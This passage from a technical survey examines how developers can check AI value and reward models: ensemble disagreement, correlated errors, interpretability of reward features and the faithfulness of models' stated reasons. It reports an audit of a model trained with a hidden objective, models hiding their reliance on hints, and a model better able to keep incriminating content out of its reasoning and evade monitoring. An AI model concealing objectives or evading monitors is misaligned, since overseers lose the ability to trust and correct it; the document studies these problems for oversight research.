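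Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspected that ensembles built from one pretrained model were too alike, so for each member they randomly gave each comparison either double weight or none. To measure errors exactly, they treated the predictions of a reward model trained on all the human data as the truth, and trained the ensembles on part of that data. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. But the correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. When they used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label, the resulting model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

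They tested only summarization, with models that are very small by current standards. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support their explanation, since ensembles with varied pretraining did better. But even those ensembles weren't varied enough to catch the mistakes their members shared.

### Why scores can't reveal a shared error

A preprint by Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proves that no amount of cleverness in comparing scores can solve this problem by itself. Leaving out any constant difference between the models' scales, the score that model j gives option x is the option's true quality plus that model's error:

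score_j(x) = q(x) + e_j(x)

Now take any function h(x). Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

q′(x) = q(x) + h(x)

e′_j(x) = e_j(x) − h(x)

The sum is the same as before:

q′(x) + e′_j(x) = q(x) + h(x) + e_j(x) − h(x) = score_j(x)

Every score stays the same, and therefore so does every difference between scores and anything else that a developer could calculate from them. But the true quality has changed. The scores fit one world in which the models are right about x and another in which they all make the same mistake. (In the proof, h averages zero over the options under consideration, so it changes which options are better rather than raising them all equally.)

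Suppose five copies of Model A each give the new option a score of 10. All five errors are 0 if the option's true quality is 10, and 10 if its true quality is 0. Setting h = −10 at this option turns the first case into the second without changing any of the scores.

If the ensemble instead contains one copy each of A and B, the 10-point gap between their scores means at least one is off by 5 points or more, but the scores don't show which.

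To find an error that all the models share, a developer needs an external anchor, meaning information about the correct verdict that doesn't depend on the models being checked. Human judgment can provide this for ordinary options, and a calculation can provide it for a maths problem. Without an anchor, the developer has to make an extra assumption, such as that at least one model in the ensemble is right. That assumption may be reasonable, but the models' scores can't confirm it.

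### The effective number of judges

The formula for averaging shows how much a shared error costs. Suppose each of J models has errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The variance of the average score's error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J] = σ² / J_eff

where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J_eff is the effective number of judges, the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate. With five models and a correlation of 0.6,

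J_eff = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

Five models are then equivalent to about one and a half independent models. Adding more helps very little, because J_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here. The same formula applies to panels of human experts.

Disagreement depends on a different part of the errors. Split each error into a part that all members share and a part unique to each member. Disagreement comes only from the unique parts, which are also the only ones that averaging reduces. For five models whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the results are:

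| Correlation ρ | Effective number of judges | Typical spread between the five scores | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 1 | 0 points | 2 points |

In this table, the ensemble whose members disagree least is also the least accurate, so a developer who chose the ensemble with the most agreement would pick the worst one.

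Searching for high scores makes the shared part more dangerous. If extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab show that the option with the highest average score among K candidates is overrated, on average, by at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the average's error. For 1,000 candidates, this limit is 3.3 points with the independent models in the first row and 6.1 points with the correlated ones in the second. The actual overstatement may be much smaller, but the limit keeps rising as the search gets larger.

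### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how similarly current language models judge. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

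Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, but the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, which is closer to what a value model does, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. The panel was also less accurate on this task than its best member (92.7% against 95.5%).

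Kohli's percentages for the sentence pairs correspond to these counts:

| | Majority of models right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine agreed | 290 | 29 |
| At least one disagreed | 430 | 251 |

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Agreement was still informative. On these questions, it was about four times as likely when the panel was right (290 of 720 cases, or 40%) as when it was wrong (29 of 280, or 10%).

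The errors may be less serious than these numbers indicate, because a third of the sentence pairs were those that had most divided the annotators, and a minority answer on those isn't necessarily a mistake. But the models' errors were also highly correlated on the easy pairs, where at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed. On those pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.7 independent votes.

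We can't make a table like this for options that nobody has judged, because calculating ρ requires knowing the errors, which requires correct verdicts. A developer can measure ρ on judged options and assume it stays the same, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members can make the same mistakes once a search moves far from the training data. The effective number of judges may therefore be lowest where the developer most needs independent opinions.

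A further problem with using another model as the anchor is that its errors can look like errors the other models share. Researchers estimate each model's error by subtracting the anchor's score from the model's, so if the anchor is wrong by 3 points, every estimate is off by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones in one of their tests, but they used a held-out model as the anchor, so the estimate may be too low. They show that using two anchors can remove the distortion if the anchors' errors are independent. When they compared anchors from two model families, the scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. The anchors therefore tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders on the questions most like value judgments, where no calculation can settle which anchor is right.

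### Choosing test cases by disagreement

Disagreement can also help researchers decide which options people should judge. In Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, two reward models score a large pool of answers to the same requests, and the method picks the pairs of answers on which they differ most. For models A and B and answers x and y, it looks for the largest value of

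| [A(x) − A(y)] − [B(x) − B(y)] |

A judge then picks the better answer in each selected pair, and the reward model that preferred it wins.

This works very well in the contentment example. The discrepancy is 0 for any two options with c = s, and (10 − 6) − (0 − 6) = 10 for the new option and the status quo. It is largest, at 20, for the new option and its opposite, where c = 0 and s = 10. If both of those options were in the pool and a model like B were in the competition, the method would find this most revealing comparison without anyone having to think of separating contentment from self-direction, which partly gets around the conceivability ceiling. A single human verdict on the comparison could then eliminate A or B.

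Luo and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 requests and ran the competition between ten reward models. They took the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models, for 450 cases in total. The best reward model agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%. The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and the lowest-ranked model did much worse than its benchmark result suggested.

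The method selects cases on which two models conflict, so usually one agrees with the judge and the other doesn't, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The rates show how the models compare with one another, but they don't measure general accuracy. A model that scores 24.9% may still be right in most cases overall.

The judge was also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. It may have the same biases as some of the reward models, in which case those models would rank higher in the competition for sharing its mistakes. Human judges would be a better reference for options they can understand, and hiring them for 450 cases would be affordable.

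The method also doesn't select cases on which all the models agree, so it can't find an error they all share. A developer who uses it should also send people a random sample of the agreed cases. If people reject the models' verdict in nine out of 100 of these, the developer can estimate that the models are wrong about 9% of the time when they agree. This estimate applies only to options like those in the sample, which again have to be ones that people can judge.

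### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models is a good reason for caution, even about options that humans can't judge, because conflicting scores for the same option can't all be right. But the disagreement matters only if it affects which option is chosen. For example, an option with c = 8 and s = 7 gets 8 from Model A and 7 from Model B. Both scores are above the status quo's 6, so a developer choosing between that option and the status quo can ignore the difference.

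Agreement is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on why the models agree. Five copies of A all give the new option 10 whether A is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that A is right. An ensemble that contains both A and B flags the option, because one model ranks it above the status quo and the other ranks it below. Training on the judged examples doesn't guarantee such an ensemble, since A and B both fit them perfectly. If pretraining makes reported contentment easier to detect than self-direction, five training runs with different random seeds may all produce A.

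Agreement is also weaker evidence that a score is correct when an AI system has searched for options that the whole ensemble scores highly. The search selects for agreement, so it will find options that every model overrates as well as options that deserve their high scores.

A developer could try to make the ensemble more varied by training a second model to match all the human judgments but disagree with A as much as possible on new options. This might produce B, but it might also produce a model like the one in the Bitcoin example, which reverses its preferences at some arbitrary point. If the developer includes every model that matches the human judgments, the ensemble will disagree about almost every new option. To leave some out, the developer has to decide which ways of extending human values are plausible, and the human judgments used in training don't settle that.

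Even models A, B and C can all make the same error. Suppose an option has c = s = 10 but also has a terrible feature that no human language has a word for, and none of the three models takes it into account. All three score the option 10, so their scores show no sign of a problem. A fourth model that ignores the same feature would also score the option 10, but researchers might learn which features the models have in common by looking inside the networks.

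## Inspecting the features a value model relies on

A developer who knows which features of an option drive a model's score can predict scores for options that nobody has tested. In the contentment example, Models A, B and C are all weighted averages of c and s. They differ only in w, the weight on contentment, which is 1 in A, 0 in B and 0.5 in C. The developer can tell the models apart by reading w, without a new scenario or a human verdict.

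The developer could also tell them apart by running each one on the new option, but the weight covers every combination of c and s, including those nobody has thought of. People can also judge the weight more easily. They may be unable to tell whether a strange plan is good but still able to say whether its score should depend only on how content people say they are.

A real reward model has billions of unlabeled weights, so researchers have to work out which features the network detects and which of those affect the score.

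### Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest method doesn't require looking inside the network. Researchers take an option, change one attribute, leave everything else alone and score it again. Starting from the status quo, where c = s = 6, four edits would give these scores:

| Value model | c = 7, s = 6 | c = 5, s = 6 | c = 6, s = 7 | c = 6, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (contentment only) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
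| B (self-direction only) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| C (equal weights) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Lower of the two features | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Every edited option breaks the link between c and s, but nobody has to judge it, because the method uses only the model's own scores. The edits need to lower features as well as raise them, because raising them alone would make it look as if the last model ignores both.

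It is harder to change just one attribute of a text. A more polite answer, for example, is usually also longer. One earlier method corrects for this by rewriting each answer twice, first removing the attribute and then restoring it. It compares the two rewrites, so both versions include the side effects of rewriting.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to name features that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. A second language model added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation was right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Across three reward models and 300 new pairs of answers, both edits worked for 38% to 48% of the features, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method that picks attributes from a fixed list. If each edit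 moved the score up or down at random, both would work 25% of the time, so the explanations contain real information, even though more than half of them fail the test.

One reward model relied on features including padding, formal wording, and precise statements of confidence that add nothing. Researchers added such features to the worse answers in human comparisons and retrained the model on the edited comparisons. Its score on a benchmark of reward-model weaknesses rose from 70% to 79%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76%, so most of the improvement may have come from extra training rather than from knowing the features.

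### Searching every one-word answer

Attribute edits can test only features that a person or a language model has suggested. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, started from the scores instead. They had each of ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

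Two models from the same developer ranked words differently. One scored forms of "love" highest and slurs and words about violence lowest. The other scored "freedom" highest and mostly fragments of computer code lowest. It also scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in answers that judges reject as unsafe, and that training therefore lowers the scores of the words themselves. A test on ordinary pairs of answers could easily have missed this problem. The search found it without anyone having to think of it in advance, so for one-word answers this method avoids part of the conceivability ceiling.

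A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found that one source of these differences is the language model a reward model is built on. The study used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma did. In both families, though, communion words outnumbered agency words in the average top ten. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training.

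The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In further experiments, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have preserved more of the original language model.

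This is underdetermination in real reward models. The human comparisons determined only part of the ranking, and the base model influenced how training settled the rest. A developer could therefore roughly forecast a reward model's leanings before training it. But the forecast is about how the model scores words, and a model that scores "freedom" highly may still approve a plan that takes freedom away without using the word.

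### Reading a concept from internal activity

As a network processes an option, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from those numbers. If h is the activity, a typical probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(v · h + b))]

Researchers fit the probe's parameters, v and b, on examples where they know whether the concept is present, then test the probe on new examples. Probes can also score options directly, as some of the methods in *Generalization Analogies* do.

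To train a probe for self-direction, a developer would need to include some options where contentment (c) and self-direction (s) differ, because otherwise the probe might detect contentment instead. People would need to say how much self-direction each option contains, but they wouldn't need to judge whether the option is good, which is often harder.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that the score depends on it. Even a network that has learned Model A might represent self-direction when it processes a plan without using it in the score. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives an example from 14 open language models. It identifies ten attention heads in each model that strongly influence its moral verdicts. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier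 words. From the output of those ten heads, a probe could tell with 83% accuracy which of five standards, such as morality or good manners, a phrase involved. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The same kind of probe was equally accurate on ten heads chosen at random.

Researchers can test whether a concept affects the score by changing the activity in the direction of v and seeing whether the score changes. Nadaf (2026) did this with two reward models in *reward-lens*. In the one from Skywork, adding a direction for "agreement" raised the score by about one point per unit. Directions for "confidence" and "hedging" also raised it, by 0.77 and 0.71 points, although the two concepts are nearly opposite. Each direction probably contains something besides the concept in its label. The agreement result would suggest higher scores for sycophantic answers, but the model gave them lower scores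 in a separate test of only two pairs.

### Splitting activity into candidate features

A probe finds only the concepts that researchers decide to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activity into candidate features without any labels:

1. Researchers record a network's activity x on a large collection of text.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and sets all but the K largest to zero.
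3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from z, and training minimises the squared difference between x and the result.
4. Researchers collect the passages that activate each feature and describe what they have in common. A language model usually writes the descriptions, because there are too many features for people to label.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score comes entirely from such features:

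score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Human comparisons determine the weights. In the larger version, M is 65,536, and 192 features are active for any one answer, so the developer can list everything that contributed to a score. Lowering a feature's weight affects only answers that activate it. The researchers report that changing the weights of safety features shifted scores on the intended dataset with little effect on another.

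The arithmetic is transparent, but the feature labels may be ambiguous. For example, one feature with a positive weight is labeled "calculations and programming". It may detect competent technical work, or it may only detect equations and code, in which case a wrong calculation would raise the score as much as a correct one. The passages that activate the feature don't settle this unless some of them contain mistakes.

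*SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers. On a test of truthfulness, it classifies four of the ten strongest features as concerning whether a statement is correct. The labels include "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also joking and pranks, which often accompany false statements without making them false. *SAFER* (2025) rates each feature of a reward model for relevance to safety and uses those with the top rating to corrupt or clean the preference data. If these features matter for safety judgments, changing the data this way should alter those judgments.

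### Removing components

Researchers can also remove part of a network, or replace its activity with activity from another input, and see whether the verdict changes. A change is stronger evidence that the model relies on that part than the part merely being active.

Nadaf compared how much each component of a reward model contributes to the score with the effect of swapping that component's activity between two answers. An ordinary reward model's score can be split exactly into contributions from its components, because the last step is a weighted sum. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the Skywork model's final processing block contributed the most, at 5.6 points, but swapping the first block's activity had the largest effect, at 30.3 points. Everything later in the model depends on information from early components, while other parts can often make up for the loss of a late one.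 Across six comparisons in two reward models, the rank correlation between contribution and effect ranged from −0.45 to 0.13. Each comparison used only one pair of answers, so the exact values are unreliable, but they show that a component with a large contribution isn't necessarily important.

A component that changes verdicts can still be easy to misinterpret. Liga and colleagues found their ten heads with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". They copied each head's output from one version of a prompt into another and measured how much the answer changed. It would be natural, but possibly wrong, to call the most influential ones moral heads.

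The researchers then tested the heads on 227 new pairs of phrases that five people had rated. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. The heads carried about the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the others, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing the heads erased 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while removing ten random heads erased 1% to 3%. The heads are therefore important for moral verdicts, but they are about as important for judgments about rudeness or carelessness.

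The sparse-autoencoder features were more misleading. Those found with moral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about cruelty. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. Such a feature could easily miss the loss of self-direction that the 200-page proposal doesn't mention.

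These results come from language models with at most 14 billion parameters completing short sentences, so they may not carry over to reward models. The evidence is also weaker for the task closest to ranking options, which was choosing between two options labelled A and B. On that task, removing the ten heads had more effect than removing any random set in only six or seven of the 14 models.

### Models that score named attributes

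Developers can avoid some of this inspection by building a model that must score options using named attributes. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios about acts such as stealing, lying and euthanasia. Participants could blame the act, support it or stay neutral. Their method groups scenarios of the same act by how people judged them, then has a language model list features that distinguish the groups. The method then learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to predict the majority verdict.

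Its predictions matched the majority about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that answered directly. Random guessing among three verdicts would score 33%, so the direct answers are a very weak baseline. Still, the result shows that a model with readable weights can capture part of how context changes people's verdicts.

A value model can have readable weights and still get an option's features wrong. In the researchers' worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The extracted features include "late at night" and "rural barn", but also "armed attacker", although the description mentions no weapon or attack. A value model with perfect weights on contentment and self-direction would fail in the same way if it recorded s = 6 for a plan in which s = 0.

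### Auditing a planted objective

Researchers who inspect an ordinary reward model can't check their findings against a known answer, because nobody knows exactly which features the model uses. They can create a case with a known answer by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to give answers with quirks that reward models supposedly overrate, then gave the model to four teams without telling them about this objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it.

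This is good evidence that inspection can reveal a hidden objective that outside testing misses. But access to the training data also helped, so inspecting the internal features doesn't fully explain the result. An objective that researchers plant may also leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident. And the model wrote answers rather than scoring options, so a similar audit of a value model would still be worth running.

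### Forecasting verdicts before seeing them

An explanation is easy to believe when it comes after the verdict. A stricter test would ask researchers to predict verdicts in advance:

1. They name a feature and say how to measure it in an option without looking at the model's score.
2. They write down how the score should change with that feature.
3. Somebody else supplies options of a new kind, in which the feature varies separately from the others.
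4. The model scores the options, and the researchers compare their forecasts with those of a simple rival, such as a rule that longer answers score higher.

Suppose a network gives every option the average of c and s, except that it gives 0 whenever s is below 2. From edits around the status quo, researchers would infer equal weights and predict a score of 5 for the new option. The network would return 0, so they would know their account was incomplete. The test compares a prediction with the model's score, not with a human judgment, so it can still be used when people can no longer judge the options, as long as someone can still measure the feature.

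He and colleagues came close to a true forecast with their edits, where they predicted the direction of a change and then checked it. But their explainer had already seen which answer scored higher, and the edited answers were close copies of the originals. So when they used its explanations to predict the original preference, the 82% to 92% accuracy was not a true forecast. The study of inherited biases predicted more broadly that differences between reward models would already be present in their base models. It confirmed this, but only for word rankings.

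Nadaf proposes a bolder experiment but has not run it. Researchers would leave one quality, such as accuracy, out of a reward model's evaluation, inspect the model, forecast which quality a chatbot would lose by training against it, and then train the chatbot to check the forecast. None of these studies completed all four steps on a new kind of option.

### Features that inspection can miss

A list of features may be incomplete. Liga and colleagues measured how much of the difference between two versions of a phrase their autoencoders captured. If d is the real difference in activity and d̂ the difference between the two reconstructions, the measure is

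R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

A value of 1 means the features capture the whole difference between the two versions, and 0 means they do no better than assuming no difference. With "morally" in the prompt, the average was below zero for 13 of 14 autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstructed each phrase fairly well but lost most of what made one version better than the other.

Developers can at least measure how much the features miss. If the features reconstruct the activity for an option badly, developers can treat any explanation of that option's score as unreliable. The model by Zhang and colleagues computes its score from the listed features alone, so the list is complete for that model. But anything the autoencoder loses can't affect the score, even if it matters.

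A new option may also activate a feature that was never active in training. In a model that adds up weighted features, one human comparison changes the weight of feature i in proportion to

(1 − P) × (zᵢ for the chosen answer − zᵢ for the rejected answer)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If zᵢ is zero for every answer in the training data, this is always zero, so human judgments never move the weight. An option that finally activates the feature gets a score that depends on an arbitrary starting value. Zhang and colleagues couldn't label features that rarely became active, so a developer may not even know what such a feature detects.

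By inspecting the model, the developer can record which features were inactive throughout training and have a person judge any option that activates one of them. Setting the weights on those features to zero would remove the arbitrary values, but the developer would then be assuming that the features don't matter.

When a familiar feature changes meaning, the change can be harder to catch because the feature is active as usual. A feature that seems to detect self-direction may instead respond to phrases such as "people choose". It would work well on ordinary proposals but fail on one in which an AI system makes every decision and persuades people that they made it themselves. Researchers can look for such failures by writing examples that separate the wording from what it describes, as Liga and colleagues did with "morally". They can test only for differences they can think of and describe.

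### From what a model uses to what it should use

Reading w = 1 shows that Model A ignores self-direction, but that is a mistake only if self-direction matters for its own sake. Inspection can't determine whether it does, just as it can't determine whether a reward model should score "freedom" above "love".

People can sometimes tell whether a value model is judging correctly by judging the features it relies on instead of the options it scores. Almost everybody would agree that padding shouldn't raise an answer's score and that mentioning a minority group shouldn't lower it. A developer can correct those errors without knowing the right score for any particular answer. This works best for plainly irrelevant features. When two features both matter, people also have to decide how much weight each deserves.

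For options beyond human judgment, what inspection reveals depends on what the network has learned. In the earlier example, an option has a terrible feature that no human language has a word for. If the network detects this feature but gives it no weight, an autoencoder might show an active feature that nobody can label, and the developer would have a reason to investigate before trusting the score. If the network doesn't detect it, inspection would find nothing unusual.

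## Judging the stated reasons instead of the verdict

Researchers who look inside a network find many features they can't label, but a value model built on a language model can also write out its reasons in ordinary words. Generative reward models routinely do this, writing a critique of two options before choosing between them.

Stated reasons might make up for the lack of human verdicts. A patient may be unable to tell whether an operation is a good idea but can still notice that the surgeon is talking about the wrong knee. Similarly, people who can't judge a novel option may be able to judge whether the reasons for a verdict are relevant, whether they leave out anything important, and whether the verdict follows from them. The argument for trusting a verdict on this basis has three premises:

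1. People understand the reasons well enough to judge them.
2. The reasons produced the verdict.
3. Verdicts that come from good reasons are usually correct.

### Turning the standards into a score

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score a reward model's reasons on three similar standards. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim, and a conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. Coverage relies on a list of the issues that matter, which a separate language model writes without seeing the reasons or the verdict. Decision support measures whether the reasons favour the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

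To calculate decision support, somebody has to set the weight of each criterion beforehand. In the contentment example, the new option beats the status quo by 4 points out of 10 on contentment and loses by 6 on self-direction. If w is the weight on contentment, the support for the new option is

0.4w − 0.6(1 − w) = w − 0.6

A reader can confirm that the reasons mention both features and still not know which verdict they support, because that depends on w.

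The method does penalise omissions. If the reasons mention only contentment, it uses the worst case for self-direction, and support falls to 0.4w − (1 − w). The reasons then justify choosing the new option only if w is above about 0.71.

### Criteria written by moral philosophers

*MOREBENCH* (2025) applies this idea to moral reasoning. It has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, or whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, 64% of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma.

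Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Reasoning scores higher when it meets the positive criteria and avoids the negative ones. The researchers tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas, using a language model as the grader.

| What the criteria assess | Average share satisfied | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
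| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations logically | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helping with the decision | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

(The paper's text gives lower averages for some rows, including 41.5% for logical weighing, but the results for individual models average 47.9%.)

These scores correlated only weakly with results on four other benchmarks, which covered user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and programming. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a developer can't assume that a model good at mathematics will also give good moral reasons.

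The scores also depend on how much a model writes down. In several model families, the smallest model did best. The researchers suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, while smaller ones write longer traces that meet more criteria. For closed models, the graded text was usually only a summary of the reasoning. A low score may therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or that it left good reasoning unwritten.

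### Instant and extended reasoning

If written reasoning produces moral verdicts, turning it off should sometimes change them. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested this on 100 scenarios. Five models answered each scenario three times instantly and three times after extended reasoning. They also chose a label for the moral theory they were applying, such as utilitarian or deontological. The table compares the majority answers in the two modes.

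| Model | Verdict changed | Label for the moral theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

The models changed the theory more often than the verdict, which suggests that some of the theory labels were added to verdicts the model would have given anyway. Some of the label changes were noise, since repeating a question in the same mode also changed the label on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens (short pieces of text) and Qwen's 2,639, so for Claude the test compared an instant answer with one that followed a sentence or two of reasoning.

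The models disagreed on 21 scenarios in instant mode. Extended reasoning increased the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but Madur acknowledges that the result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The scenarios have no correct labels and weren't validated by an independent panel of ethicists, so the study measures how often reasoning changed a verdict, not whether the change was an improvement.

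### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

Stated reasons are faithful if they describe what led the model to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why it is hard to judge faithfulness by reading the reasons. In faithful reasoning, the question influences the reasoning, which determines the answer. But a model can also get its answer directly from the question and write reasons to match. Those reasons would predict the answer perfectly without having caused it. Researchers can test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

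Another common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The same review describes reasoning models as more faithful than other language models but still far from perfect.

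Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a chain of reasoning mattered. They stopped a model before and after a step, had it finish the problem 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer with the step) − P(same answer without it)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The two remarks read almost alike, but only the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, made a difference, raising the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped much more when the final answer was wrong than when it was right.

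A step can also score zero because the model would have made the same point later, so a low score doesn't prove that the point was irrelevant to the answer. The models were also small and were solving mathematics problems. Still, the result suggests that reading a model's stated reasons may not reveal which one was decisive.

Du and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. This is less reassuring for moral verdicts than for long calculations. In Madur's test, the models gave the same verdict without extended reasoning at least 91% of the time, so they seldom needed it.

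The moral reasons a model gives may also be partly a matter of style. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected over 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and sorted them by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Stages 5 and 6, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% of typical human responses. The stage hardly varied with the dilemma. The researchers conclude that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners. That may be too strong, since a person with firm principles would also appeal to them every time. There is better evidence that the reasons are partly style in a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, which often gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage. For most models, the reasons and the choices broadly matched.

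Stated reasons can also be true but incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can detect what matters about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A model may seem faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

Models can become harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their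 reasoning. For value models, one way is to check whether the stated reasons appear among the network's internal features.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Even reasons that did produce a verdict support it only if good reasons tend to lead to correct verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when reward models compared chatbot answers, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a smaller open model. A model choosing between two answers can be right by luck half the time, whereas in mathematics an invalid argument is unlikely to produce the right number, and correct answers there hardly ever came with flawed critiques.

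Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Suppose a model judges 100 comparisons and gets 75 right, and that 20 of the correct verdicts and all 25 wrong ones have flawed critiques. Then all 55 verdicts with sound critiques are correct, compared with 20 of the 45 with flawed critiques. In that case, a sound critique would be strong evidence that the verdict is correct.

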